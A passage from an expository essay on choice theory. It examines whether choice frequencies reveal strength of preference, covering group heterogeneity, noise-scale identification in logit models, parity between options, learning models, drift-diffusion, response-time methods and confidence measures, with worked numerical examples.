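The frequencies in these experiments come from groups, and groups can violate strong transitivity even if every member satisfies it. Si takes an example from an experiment in which people chose between snacks. They picked KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. Strong transitivity requires at least 84 per cent. Perhaps chocolate is hard to compare with fruit. But the same frequencies would arise if nobody found any choice difficult and the group consisted of four types of people who always followed these rankings:

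| Share of the group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Si developed a test to separate the two explanations. It works out which group frequencies can arise from some mixture of people whose individual choices satisfy simple scalability. It then measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest of these, and checks whether sampling error could account for the difference. The analyst doesn't need to know how many types of people there are or what they prefer.

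Some patterns fit only one explanation. Suppose a group picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent. If each person follows a fixed ranking, at most 10 per cent rank B above A and at most 10 per cent rank C above B. At least 80 per cent therefore rank A above B and B above C, so the group should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The same limit applies when people waver, as long as each person's choices satisfy simple scalability.

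| A over B, B over C, A over C | Could differences in difficulty alone explain it? | Could differences between people alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Yes, if distances can violate the triangle inequality | No |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | No | Yes |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.10 | No | No, but both together could |

Si applied the test to the snack experiment and to one in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the violations of strong transitivity well on their own. They accounted for more of the observed choices than differences in difficulty did, although that explanation is more restrictive and fits less randomly generated data. A researcher who treated each group as a single person might have mistaken disagreement between people for difficulty in comparing the options.

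This is a serious problem for evidence from pooled choices, possibly including the rectangles. If some inmates overestimated one shape and others overestimated another, they could have produced the same percentages without finding either comparison harder. That possibility doesn't show that all comparisons are equally easy for any one person. The lottery experiment is also harder to explain by disagreement, because the experimenters adjusted the risky and safer lotteries separately for each student. If a student is exactly indifferent between them, simple scalability implies that he picks the dominating lottery equally often over each, and averaging equal frequencies across students can't produce 95 and 78 per cent.

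The adjustment was only approximate, but it would have to be very poor to explain the difference. In a logit model with two equal groups, where everyone picks the dominating lottery over the safer one 95 per cent of the time, one group would have to pick the safer lottery over the risky one about 94 per cent of the time and the other group only about 6 per cent.

Changes within each student are harder to rule out. A student who feels cautious on some trials and bold on others is like a mixed group of people. He could pick the two adjusted lotteries equally often without finding them hard to compare. His choices would then violate strong transitivity for the same reason as those of the woman who longs for Paris only on some days. Whether his mood changes or the comparison is difficult, he picks the dominating lottery more reliably over the safer lottery than over the risky one, even if it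 is better than both by the same amount on average.

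## Can a utility gap be told apart from the amount of noise?

In the moderate utility model, an observer who sees only choice frequencies can't tell a small utility gap between similar options from a large gap between dissimilar ones. Even if all the options are equally easy to compare, the observer can't tell a small gap with little noise from a large gap with more noise.

### Only the ratio matters

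Suppose each option's momentary value is its utility plus a random term, and λ sets the size of the random terms. A person picks a over b when

u(a) + λε(a) > u(b) + λε(b),

which we can rearrange as

(u(a) − u(b))/λ > ε(b) − ε(a).

The right-hand side has the same distribution whatever the utilities and λ are, so the choice probability depends only on the utility gap divided by the noise scale. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so it applies to the normal curve as well as the logistic. In the table, "noise" means the noise scale for the logistic curve and the standard deviation of the difference between the two random terms for the normal curve.

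| Utility gap | Noise | Gap divided by noise | Probability, logistic | Probability, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

More data doesn't separate the gap from the noise. If a man with a gap of 3 and noise of 3 makes a million choices, we learn very precisely that his choice probability is 0.73, which is also the probability for a gap of 1 and noise of 1. Analysts usually deal with this by setting the noise scale to 1. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is just another way of saying that the data determine only the ratio of gap to noise.

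If the noise is constant, the ratios of utility gaps don't depend on how much noise there is, so the woman's preference for tea over coffee is still 5.4 times as strong as her preference for apples over pears. But if she chooses tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time and her neighbour does so 75 per cent of the time, she may care more about the difference, or her choices may be less noisy. The same doubt arises when we compare one person's choices on different occasions, or her answers to a survey with her purchases in a shop.

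### Why willingness to pay cancels the noise

Economists often avoid the problem by dividing one estimate by another. Hess and Rose use a Danish survey from 2004 in which 2,197 people chose between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. In the simplest logit model, each extra minute lowered a route's utility by 0.0365 and each extra krone lowered it by 0.0578. Both numbers are really utilities divided by the noise scale. Their ratio is

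0.0365/0.0578 = 0.63 kroner per minute,

or about 38 kroner an hour. If the respondents had chosen with half as much noise, both coefficients would have doubled and the value of an hour would have stayed the same.

The ratio still depends on the rest of the model. When Hess and Rose allowed the noise to vary between respondents but still assumed that everyone valued time equally, their estimate of that value fell from 38 kroner an hour to 9. They don't endorse the second figure, because under those assumptions every difference between people has to count as a difference in noise.

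Averaging the ratio over people can also fail. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, warn that if price sensitivity is normally distributed across the population, some people's sensitivity will be almost exactly zero. Dividing by it gives enormous positive and negative values, so the average willingness to pay is undefined.

### Swait and Louviere's test

Suppose the woman chooses tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time at weekends and only 75 per cent of the time on weekdays. We can't tell from this pair alone whether her tastes change or she just pays less attention before work. Her choices between other drinks can help, because extra noise shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor. Here are two possible sets of weekday choices, with the log-odds in brackets:

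| | Tea over coffee | Coffee over cocoa | Ratio of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekends | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.60 (0.41) | 5.4 |
| Weekdays, if only the noise changes | 0.75 (1.10) | 0.55 (0.20) | 5.5 |
| Weekdays, if her tastes change | 0.75 (1.10) | 0.75 (1.10) | 1 |

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this idea into a statistical test in 1993. The test compares how well three models fit the two sets of choices. It measures fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the choices people made. Suppose, for example, that the woman made 200 choices from each pair in each setting, and that her weekday choices were those in the second row.

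1. Fit the two settings separately. This takes four numbers, a weekend gap and a weekday gap for each pair.
2. Fit them together with the same two gaps, but let the weekday noise differ from the weekend noise. This takes three numbers. Twice the loss in log-likelihood is less than 0.01. If her relative tastes were the same in both settings, chance would push this figure above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so we have no reason to think that they differ.
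3. Now require the noise to be the same too, which leaves two numbers. Twice the further loss is 17, far above 3.84, so we reject equal noise. The estimate from the second step is that weekdays are about twice as noisy.

If the second step had shown that her relative tastes differed between the two settings, we would have had to stop there, because the ratio of the two noise scales has no definite value unless the settings have some utility gaps in common.

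*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* applies the test to four sets of choices between modes of transport, which differed in whether the researchers used the modes' names in designing the survey and in presenting it. The researchers accepted that the coefficients were the same in all four. Forcing the noise to be equal as well lowered the log-likelihood from −3028.4 to −3034.6. Twice the loss is 12.4 (the article prints 12.8), which exceeds the critical value of 7.82 for four data sets, so equal noise is rejected. The names therefore seem to have changed how consistently people chose without changing the relative importance of the features. An analyst who compared the raw coefficients might have concluded that the names changed people's tastes.

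Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, argue that researchers should make this correction whenever they compare data from different sources, such as ratings, rankings and market purchases. These sources generally contain different amounts of noise, so their coefficients will differ even if the underlying tastes are identical.

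The test can detect that the woman has come to care more about tea relative to cocoa, but not that she has come to care more about all her drinks. This is a serious limitation for measuring strength of preference. The test shows whether the utility gaps in one setting are proportional to those in the other, and if they are, we attribute the common factor to noise. But she might care twice as much about all her drinks at weekends, when she has time to enjoy them, and her choices would be the same as if the noise had halved.

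### The dispute over differences in noise

Swait and Louviere's test compares data sets. More ambitious models are meant to estimate how much noise varies from person to person within one data set, while also allowing people to have different tastes. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) introduced one such model and compared it with simpler ones on ten data sets. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (Greene and Hensher, 2010) used a similar model. Hess and Rose objected that no such model can separate differences in noise from differences in taste.

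Their argument is easiest to follow with two features, such as time and cost. Let β₁ and β₂ be how much a person minds an extra minute and an extra krone, and let λ be that person's noise scale. The choices reveal only θ₁ = β₁/λ and θ₂ = β₂/λ. People with little noise will have a high θ₁ and a high θ₂, so the two will be correlated across the population. If the noise is unrelated to tastes,

Cov(ln θ₁, ln θ₂) = Cov(ln β₁, ln β₂) + Var(ln λ).

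We can estimate the left-hand side from the data, but not how much each of the two terms on the right contributes to it. People who mind delays may also tend to mind expense, or they may choose more consistently.

Hess and Rose showed this with the Danish routes. They fitted four models, assuming that people's sensitivities and noise scales were lognormally distributed. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

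| Are tastes for time and cost correlated? | Does noise vary between people? | Number of parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| No | Yes | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Yes | No | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | −9,323.9 |

Letting the noise vary between people improves the fit by 136, and letting tastes be correlated, without any variation in noise, improves it by the same amount. These two models are the same model written in two ways, and their fits differ only because of errors in the simulations used to estimate them. The improvement therefore doesn't show that some people choose more noisily than others, even though in the first model someone one standard deviation noisier than the median person has 6.4 times as much noise. A model with both features has one parameter too many, so infinitely many combinations of its parameters fit equally well. The estimate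 that Hess and Rose happened to get attributes almost all the correlation to tastes, and its variation in noise isn't statistically significant.

Earlier researchers had often found that adding variable noise improved the fit even in models that allowed tastes to be correlated. Hess and Rose found the same when they assumed normal curves for the sensitivities themselves, with a gain of 307 for one extra parameter. They attribute such gains to the shape of the curves. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one produces a lopsided distribution with long tails, which may fit better whether or not the noise varies. The normal curves were already a poor description, since in the version with uncorrelated tastes they imply that about 35 per cent of people prefer a slower route and 9 per cent a more expensive one.

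Hess and Rose say that Fiebig and colleagues conceded that their model could be understood as merely allowing more flexible distributions. Hess and Rose think this is the only correct interpretation.

Hess and Train illustrate the same problem with buyers of efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to a rebate may also respond strongly to cheap credit, which raises the correlation between the two sensitivities. Buyers who dislike borrowing may want the rebate and ignore the credit, which lowers the correlation. Differences between buyers in the amount of noise also raise it. If the overall correlation is 0.3, the data don't show how much each of these three factors contributes.

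With more than two features, one can at least test whether noise alone could explain the correlation. If people's tastes for different features are unrelated and only the noise creates correlation, the covariance in the formula above must be the same for every pair of features. Hess and Train accept a test of this kind, but passing it lets the analyst conclude only that the pattern is consistent with noise being the only source of correlation. A small data set might pass even if there were other sources.

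Calling all of this "noise" is also slightly misleading. Hess and Train define noise as the influence of everything the researcher left out of the model. A driver who always takes the prettier road may never waver, but if the researcher recorded only time and cost, his choices will look nearly random. His estimated coefficients will then be small and his noise scale large, although he has a strong preference for scenery.

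This criticism doesn't apply to Swait and Louviere's test in the same way. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the noise to something the researcher has measured, such as the question format. But they warn that these models may still mistake differences in taste for differences in noise. They also suggest adding other evidence about the noise, such as survey measures of how engaged each respondent was.

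### When even the direction is in doubt

So far the shape of the noise has been fixed and only its size unknown. If the shape is unknown too, even the direction claim can fail, as it did when the woman usually picked the apple but liked the pear more on average. A higher choice frequency doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that on nine days in ten the woman values tea 1 unit more than coffee. On the tenth day she has slept badly and wants coffee much more. She chooses tea 90 per cent of the time in each of these cases:

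| Tea is better on nine days by | Coffee is better on the tenth by | Average gap in favour of tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | −1.1 |

In the last case, she would be better off with coffee if she had to order the same drink every day for a year. We could construct such a table for any frequency below 100 per cent. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose response times as a way round this.)

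The noise doesn't have to be as odd as the woman's. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a man chooses between 1 euro for certain and a 5 per cent chance of 20 euros. His utility from x euros is x^α, where α reflects his attitude to risk and each day is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. He takes the gamble when α is above 1, so he picks the sure euro 60 per cent of the time. But the sure euro is better by at most 0.83 on his cautious days, while the gamble is better by up to 2.31 on his bold days. The gamble therefore has the higher average utility, 1.05 compared with 1, even though he chooses it less often.

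I think this example also shows a problem with averaging. The formula gives 1 euro a utility of 1 in every mood. We could instead give 20 euros a utility of 1 in every mood, by dividing each day's utilities by 20^α. His choices on each day would be the same, but the sure euro would now have the higher average utility, 0.096 against 0.05 for the gamble. Comparing one man's utilities across his moods requires a common unit, just as comparing two people's utilities does.

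One could use the median gap instead of the average gap. The median is positive whenever the person picks the first option more than half the time. But median gaps don't give a utility scale, because they don't add up as averages do. The median gap between tea and cocoa need not equal the median gap between tea and coffee plus the median gap between coffee and cocoa.

Each further assumption about the noise allows a stronger conclusion:

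| What we assume about the noise | What choice probabilities then reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even which option has the higher average utility |
| It is symmetric around zero | Which option has the higher utility |
| It also has the same distribution for every pair | Which of two gaps is larger |
| That distribution also has a known shape, such as the logistic | The ratio of two gaps |
| We also know its size | The gaps themselves |

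The assumption in the third row lets us draw inferences about pairs that nobody has offered. If the woman picks tea over cocoa more often than tea over coffee, coffee must have a higher utility than cocoa. The assumption fails when some pairs are harder to compare than others, as with the trips to Paris and Rome. Assuming equal noise can also affect which theory of choice seems right. In a study of risky choices cited by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Buschena and Zilberman found that the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when they assumed equal noise for all choices. When they let the noise vary, none of the alternatives did better than expected utility.

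### Choosing an anchor

To compare the woman with her neighbour, we need to assume that some quantity is the same for both of them. Suppose they make these choices:

| | Woman | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses tea over coffee | 90% | 75% |
| Chooses an apple over a pear | 60% | 55% |
| Discount at which coffee is chosen half the time | 60 cents | 90 cents |

Which of them has the stronger preference for tea over coffee depends on the anchor:

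| Anchor | Woman's tea–coffee gap as a multiple of the neighbour's |
|---|---|
| Both have the same noise scale | 2 |
| Both have the same gap between an apple and a pear | 1 |
| A cent is worth the same to both | 0.67 |

Analysts can easily assume equal noise without noticing, because most software sets the noise scale to 1 for everyone. The assumption requires the two people being compared to be equally attentive and equally affected by things the analyst didn't record. Edgeworth's principle amounts to the same assumption on the logistic curve, where the just-noticeable difference is a fixed multiple of the noise scale.

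The second anchor takes a comparison that both people have made and assumes that it matters equally to them, but there is little reason to think that two people care equally about apples and pears. Small gaps also make poor anchors because of sampling error. With 200 choices, the neighbour's log-odds for the fruit is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.14, and any error in it carries over to every comparison that uses it. A pair with a larger gap would be better, as long as neither person chooses the same option every time.

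If the gap is measured in money, the amount of noise doesn't affect the result, provided the noise is symmetric. The discount at which someone picks coffee half the time then exactly makes up for the gap between the drinks. But comparing two people's discounts assumes that a cent matters equally to both, which it may not if one is richer, as with the football fans.

That objection has less force when we compare the woman with herself, because she is about as rich on a Tuesday as on a Saturday. If she needs a 60-cent discount on both days before she picks coffee half the time, her preference for tea probably hasn't weakened, and the fall from 90 to 75 per cent reflects noisier choices on weekdays. The anchor is less reliable for comparing her survey answers with her café purchases, because she may not mind spending imaginary money as much as her own.

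## Does an even split mean that the options are close, or that the chooser is unsure?

At one frequency, the noise scale seems not to matter. If someone picks each of two options half the time, the log-odds is zero, so the logit model gives a utility gap of zero whatever the noise scale is. But people can split their choices evenly for at least three reasons:

- *The options are nearly equal in value.* A woman chooses between two brands of tea that she likes about equally.
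- *The chooser doesn't know which option is better.* A doctor can treat a rare infection with either of two drugs. One cures 90 per cent of patients and the other 30 per cent, but nobody knows which is which, and the results take years to appear. She follows a hunch each time and ends up giving each drug to half her patients.
- *The options have no precise ranking.* A student is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. She knows a great deal about both. Neither seems better, but she wouldn't call them exactly equal.

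The doctor's choices are evenly split even though one drug is much better than the other. If someone told her which was better, her cure rate would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. The woman would gain almost nothing from learning more about the teas, and the student already knows the facts.

### Adding a little to one option

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz proposed a test that distinguishes the student's case from the woman's. If two options are exactly equal in value, any improvement to one, however small, makes it better than the other. If a slightly higher salary for lawyers leaves the student as torn as before, the two careers were not equal.

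The philosopher Ruth Chang applied this test to a cup of coffee and a cup of tea in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Her argument has four steps:

1. To a certain drinker, neither cup tastes better than the other.
2. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea.
3. It would still not taste better than the coffee.
4. If the original cups were equally good, anything better than the tea would also be better than the coffee. So they are not equally good.

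Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks we can compare them, but that they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The argument has the same structure as the one about the trips to Paris and Rome.

A common reply, which the philosopher Donald Regan defended, is that the drinker may simply be uncertain. Perhaps the coffee or the tea tastes better to her by more than the extra fragrance is worth, but she can't tell which. The first step would then establish only her ignorance, not anything about how good the drinks are. Chang chose drinks partly to block this reply, because a person seems to be the authority on how things taste to her. But someone who has taken only a sip of each may not know which she would enjoy more over a whole cup.

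The doctor illustrates how ignorance can imitate incomparability. Suppose the first drug comes in a new version that causes milder headaches. The new version is certainly better than the old one, but she still doesn't know whether it is better than the second drug. If her hunches are strong and vary from patient to patient, the milder headaches will hardly change her choices. (If she considered both drugs exactly equally likely to be the good one, the milder headaches should settle the matter every time, because they would make the first drug the better bet.)

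We have to adapt the test for noisy choices, because a woman who sometimes misjudges teas won't always choose the improved one, even if the two brands were equally good before. As with the two trips, we should check whether she chooses the improved tea as often over the rival brand as over its own original version. If she doesn't, the even split between the brands did not come from equal utilities with the same noise for every pair, but her choices can't show whether she is uncertain about the brands or finds them impossible to rank.

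### When the chooser is still learning

The economist Paulo Natenzon modelled choice under this kind of uncertainty in *Random Choice and Learning* (2019). As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues summarise it, a person starts out believing that each option's utility comes from the same normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She then receives a noisy signal about each option, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

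With two options and equally precise signals, she picks the option with the higher signal. The probability of picking a over b is therefore

P(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) × √t / √(2(1 − r))).

Here Φ is the normal curve, t is the precision of the signals, and r is the correlation between their errors. Precision rises as she becomes more familiar with the options. Correlation is high when the options are similar, and the shared errors cancel out when she compares them, as in Thurstone's general law.

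| Utility gap | Precision | Correlation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.53 |

The first four rows have the same utility gap, but the choice probability ranges from almost an even split to 87 per cent. The last row resembles the doctor's choice, with a gap six times as large as in the first four rows and a chooser who has almost no information.

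Unequal familiarity can even reverse the usual choice. Suppose the woman knows that tea has a utility of 0.5 for her, and a café adds a new drink whose utility for her is 2. Her signal about the new drink is poor, with a standard deviation of 2. By Bayes' rule, her estimate of the drink's utility is only a fifth of the signal, so she orders it only if the signal is above 2.5, which happens 40 per cent of the time. She picks tea the other 60 per cent, although she would like the new drink much better. She is choosing correctly given what she knows, but an analyst who relied on the direction claim would get her preference wrong.

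Adding a third option can also change her choices by giving her information about the other two. Suppose she knows almost nothing about jobs A and B and is split evenly between them. She is then offered job C. She knows almost nothing about C either, but it is so similar to B that she can tell B is better. Learning this raises her expected utility for B from 0 to 0.56, while her expected utility for A stays at 0. She now prefers B, although the jobs are worth what they were before. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

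More time to decide can expose some even splits. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the log-odds of choosing a over b with t seconds to decide are

(u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b),

where λ(t) is the noise scale, which falls as the person gets more time, and α is an initial bias towards each option. With no time at all, her choices reflect only the bias, which might come from the layout of a menu. Suppose tea is 1 unit better than coffee, the noise scale is 1 at five seconds, and she has a bias of 1 towards coffee. The two effects cancel, and she splits her choices evenly. If a longer deadline halves the noise scale, the log-odds rise to 1 and she chooses tea 73 per cent of the time. If the drinks were equally good and she had no bias, the split would stay even at any deadline. More time doesn't help the doctor, because nobody has the information she needs.

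### How evidence builds up to a decision

An experimenter can also let people take as long as they like and measure how long that is. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the drift-diffusion model in 1978 to explain both choices and decision times. In its simplest form, a decision between a and b works like this:

1. The person's evidence starts at zero, halfway between a boundary at +B, where she picks a, and one at −B, where she picks b.
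2. The evidence moves at an average rate v, called the drift. The drift points towards the option with the higher utility and is faster when the utility gap is larger.
3. Random noise of size s pushes the evidence up and down on the way.
4. She chooses when the evidence first reaches a boundary.

The choice probability is

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/s²)).

This is the logit formula, with a noise scale of s²/(2kB) if the drift is k times the utility gap. So a more cautious person, who sets her boundaries further apart, has a smaller noise scale.

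The mean decision time follows from how far the evidence has moved by the end. It finishes at +B with probability P(a,b) and at −B otherwise, so its average final position is B × (2P(a,b) − 1). Since it moves at an average rate of v,

mean decision time = B × (2P(a,b) − 1) / v.

When the drift is zero, the mean time is B²/s². (Measured response times are longer, because they include the time it takes to see the options and press a button.)

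Now double the drift and halve the boundary. Their product doesn't change, so the choice probability stays the same. But B/v falls to a quarter of what it was, and so does the mean decision time. Here are that comparison and three ways of producing an even split, with s set to 1 and time in seconds:

| | Drift | Boundary | Choice probability | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker preference, more caution | 1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
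| Stronger preference, less caution | 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| No drift, more caution | 0 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| No drift, less caution | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Drift of 2 towards a on half the days and towards b on the rest | 2 or −2 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Choice frequencies alone can't separate the first two rows, but decision times can. With both, an analyst can work out the drift (v) and the boundary (B) relative to the noise (s). Their absolute scale is still undetermined, because multiplying v, B and s by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times.

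Even splits are harder to interpret. If the choices are slow, that suggests the evidence favours neither option, perhaps because the options are equally good or because the person has no useful information about which is better. The woman with the two teas and a doctor without any hunches would both choose slowly. If the choices are quick, the person may have strong preferences that change from day to day, or may not be taking much care.

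The model also implies that people take longest over choices where the least seems to be at stake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this looks paradoxical to an economist. They explain this by arguing that discovering one is indifferent takes longer than recognising a clear preference. In some later versions of the model, the boundaries move closer together as time passes, so the person settles for weaker evidence.

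### What response times identify

In 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also published a way to use response times without assuming a drift-diffusion process or any particular curve for the noise. They assume that the person has a momentary utility gap between the options on each occasion, and that she chooses faster when this gap is larger, whichever option it favors. The rule that links the gap to the speed must be the same for both options, but the analyst doesn't need to know its exact form.

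On these assumptions, a has the higher average utility if, by every time limit t, the person has chosen a at least as often as b, and at some limits more often:

P(a,b) × F_a(t) ≥ P(b,a) × F_b(t) for all t.

F_a(t) is the share of her choices of a that she makes within t seconds, and F_b(t) is the same for b. The condition rules out the case in which she usually slightly prefers a but occasionally strongly prefers b, because her choices of b would then be very fast.

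The woman who liked the apple 1 unit more on six days in ten and the pear 4 units more on the other four was such a case. Suppose her decision time in seconds is 1 divided by the size of the gap, so that she takes a second to choose the apple and a quarter of a second to choose the pear. Within half a second, she has chosen the pear on 40 per cent of all days and the apple on none, so the condition fails and the analyst doesn't wrongly conclude that she prefers apples. He can't conclude that she prefers pears either, because within a second she has chosen the apple more often. He would need to know more about how her speed depends on the gap to do so. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows that if he knew this relationship exactly, he could recover the whole distribution of her momentary gaps.

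When the choices are split exactly evenly, the condition depends entirely on speed. If the person chooses b more slowly than a, a has the higher average utility. If she chooses both equally fast, she counts as indifferent under this method. That result reflects whatever drives her choices, including her beliefs. If the doctor prescribes both drugs equally fast, she counts as indifferent between them even if one cures 90 per cent of her patients and the other cures 30 per cent.

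An analyst who assumes that the noise is symmetric can also use response times to compare the sizes of utility gaps. For the woman who usually picks tea over coffee, the analyst finds the response time within which she picks tea on half of all occasions. With symmetric noise, her momentary gap is above its average on half of all occasions, and those are the occasions when she picks tea fastest. The slowest of these choices is made when the gap equals its average, so its response time depends only on the average gap. A shorter time indicates a larger average gap.

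| | Tea over coffee | Apple over pear |
|---|---|---|
| Choice frequency | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Time by which she has made this choice on half of all occasions, first case | 0.8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| The same, second case | 0.8 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

In the first case, both the response times and the choice frequencies indicate that she prefers tea to coffee more strongly than she prefers apples to pears. In the second, her preference for apples over pears is stronger, but she chooses between them less consistently because her fruit choices are noisier. When the amount of noise differs between pairs, response times can therefore support or overturn a claim about which preference is stronger, provided that the same rule relates strength of preference to response speed in both pairs.

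If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can replace the link function when predicting new choices. Suppose that when the woman chooses between coffee and cocoa, she picks coffee within 1.5 seconds on half of all occasions. When she chooses between tea and cocoa, she picks tea within that time on 88 per cent of all occasions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she should then choose tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time.

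### How well the method works

The condition that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise often reveals a preference, but not always. Benkert and colleagues report that it does so for slightly more than 60 per cent of the stochastic choices in data from John Clithero. For the rest, the analyst must add an assumption such as symmetry or leave the preference undecided.

With symmetry, the method correctly predicted 81 per cent of choices between snacks that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had left out of the estimation. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, then compared it with standard methods on two sets of choices between gambles:

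| | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Response-time method | 76% | 72% |
| Best standard method | 60% | 59% |

The standard methods assumed a formula for utility and a curve for the noise, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani attribute the methods' poor results to those assumptions. But when the two researchers also assumed that the noise was the same for every pair, in order to predict exact choice frequencies, the response-time method lost its advantage. The percentages in the table measure how well the method predicts which option people choose, so they are evidence that it ranks options well, but they don't test whether the inferred gaps are the right size.

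Other researchers have used the condition to decide whether odd choices come from noise or from preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Fehr, cited by Benkert and colleagues, examined violations of stochastic transitivity in several experiments. They found that a sizable fraction of the choices involved revealed intransitive preferences, so no set of utilities with added noise could explain them.

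Response times can also distinguish two kinds of even split in a group. Most people may be nearly indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one option and half the other. Benkert and colleagues reason that a treatment such as a nudge will change more choices in a nearly indifferent group, whose responses should also be slower. In the vast majority of comparisons, they correctly predicted from response times before the treatment which subgroup it would affect more.

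### When a fast choice isn't a strong preference

The method depends on people choosing more slowly when the gap between the options is smaller. Much laboratory evidence supports this link, as does some evidence from outside the laboratory. Benkert and colleagues cite a study by David Card and colleagues in which journal editors took longer over papers whose quality made the decision close. But several other things also affect speed.

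Caution also affects response times. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who sets her boundaries twice as far apart takes four times as long when the drift is zero. If the woman is more careful when choosing between drinks than between fruit, comparing her times will understate her preference between the drinks. People also differ in how fast they read and press buttons. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's response time by the time she takes to answer a simple question, such as one about her age. This corrects for her general speed, but not for extra care on particular choices.

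Habit is harder to correct for. A man who orders tea every morning may do so instantly, whether or not he likes it much more than coffee. If he has to stop and think before he orders coffee, equally strong preferences for the two drinks no longer lead to equally fast choices. Even the conclusion about which drink he prefers may then be wrong.

Some fast choices are mistakes. In *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016) studied games in which players decide how much to contribute to a public good. Some researchers had taken the high contributions of fast players as a sign that people are intuitively generous. Recalde and colleagues varied the contribution that would earn a player the most money. When that amount was in the lower half of the scale, fast players gave more than slow ones, but when it was in the upper half, they gave less. Generosity doesn't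 explain this reversal, but carelessness could. If fast players often choose carelessly, their average contribution will be closer to the middle of the scale, which is above the most profitable amount in the first case and below it in the second.

Easy comparisons cause the opposite problem from habit, because a quick choice makes a small gap in value look large. Savage's child immediately chose the bicycle with the bell over the one without it. Under the assumptions of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a small gap should produce a slow choice, however little noise there is. An analyst who relied on those assumptions would correctly conclude that the child prefers the bicycle with the bell, but would greatly overestimate how much the bell is worth.

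### Asking people how sure they are

Experimenters can also ask people directly about their uncertainty. In *Confidence in Value-Based Choice* (2013), Benedetto De Martino and colleagues had people choose between snacks, rate their confidence in each choice, and separately state how much they would pay for each snack. When people were confident, they more consistently chose the snack they would pay more for, even when the difference in price was the same.

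This suggests that confidence reflects how noisy a person's choices are, as well as the difference in utility between the options. An analyst who ignored people's confidence could mistake noisier choices for weaker preferences.

Tomas Folke and colleagues, including De Martino, found further support in *Explicit Representation of Confidence Informs Future Value-Based Decisions* (2016). When a choice came up again, people were more likely to change their minds if they had first made it with low confidence. Their confident choices also violated transitivity less often.

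Asking someone how confident she is in her choice won't reveal why she is unsure. A woman choosing between two equally good teas and a doctor choosing between two untested drugs could both say they are only 50 per cent sure they have picked the better option.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how much a lottery was worth to them, and then how certain they were that its true worth to them was close to that amount. Those who were less certain adjusted their valuations less when the chance of winning changed. Suppose one person values a 10 per cent chance of $100 at $12 and a 90 per cent chance at $85, while another values them at $30 and $65. The second person may be less sure what the lotteries are worth, rather than less concerned about the odds. Enke and Graeber also made some lotteries more complicated, which lowered people's certainty and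 made their valuations less responsive to the odds. This is better evidence that uncertainty affects valuations than the correlation alone, since some people may give lower answers to any question about certainty.

We could also ask each chooser how large the gap between the two options might be. The woman could say with confidence that the teas differ in value to her by a few cents at most. The doctor would have to say that the first drug might cure 60 per cent more of her patients than the second, or 60 per cent fewer. The student may give just as wide a range for the difference between her two careers. To tell her apart from the doctor, we would have to give both more information and see whose range narrowed.

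## Do choice frequencies agree with other measures of strength?

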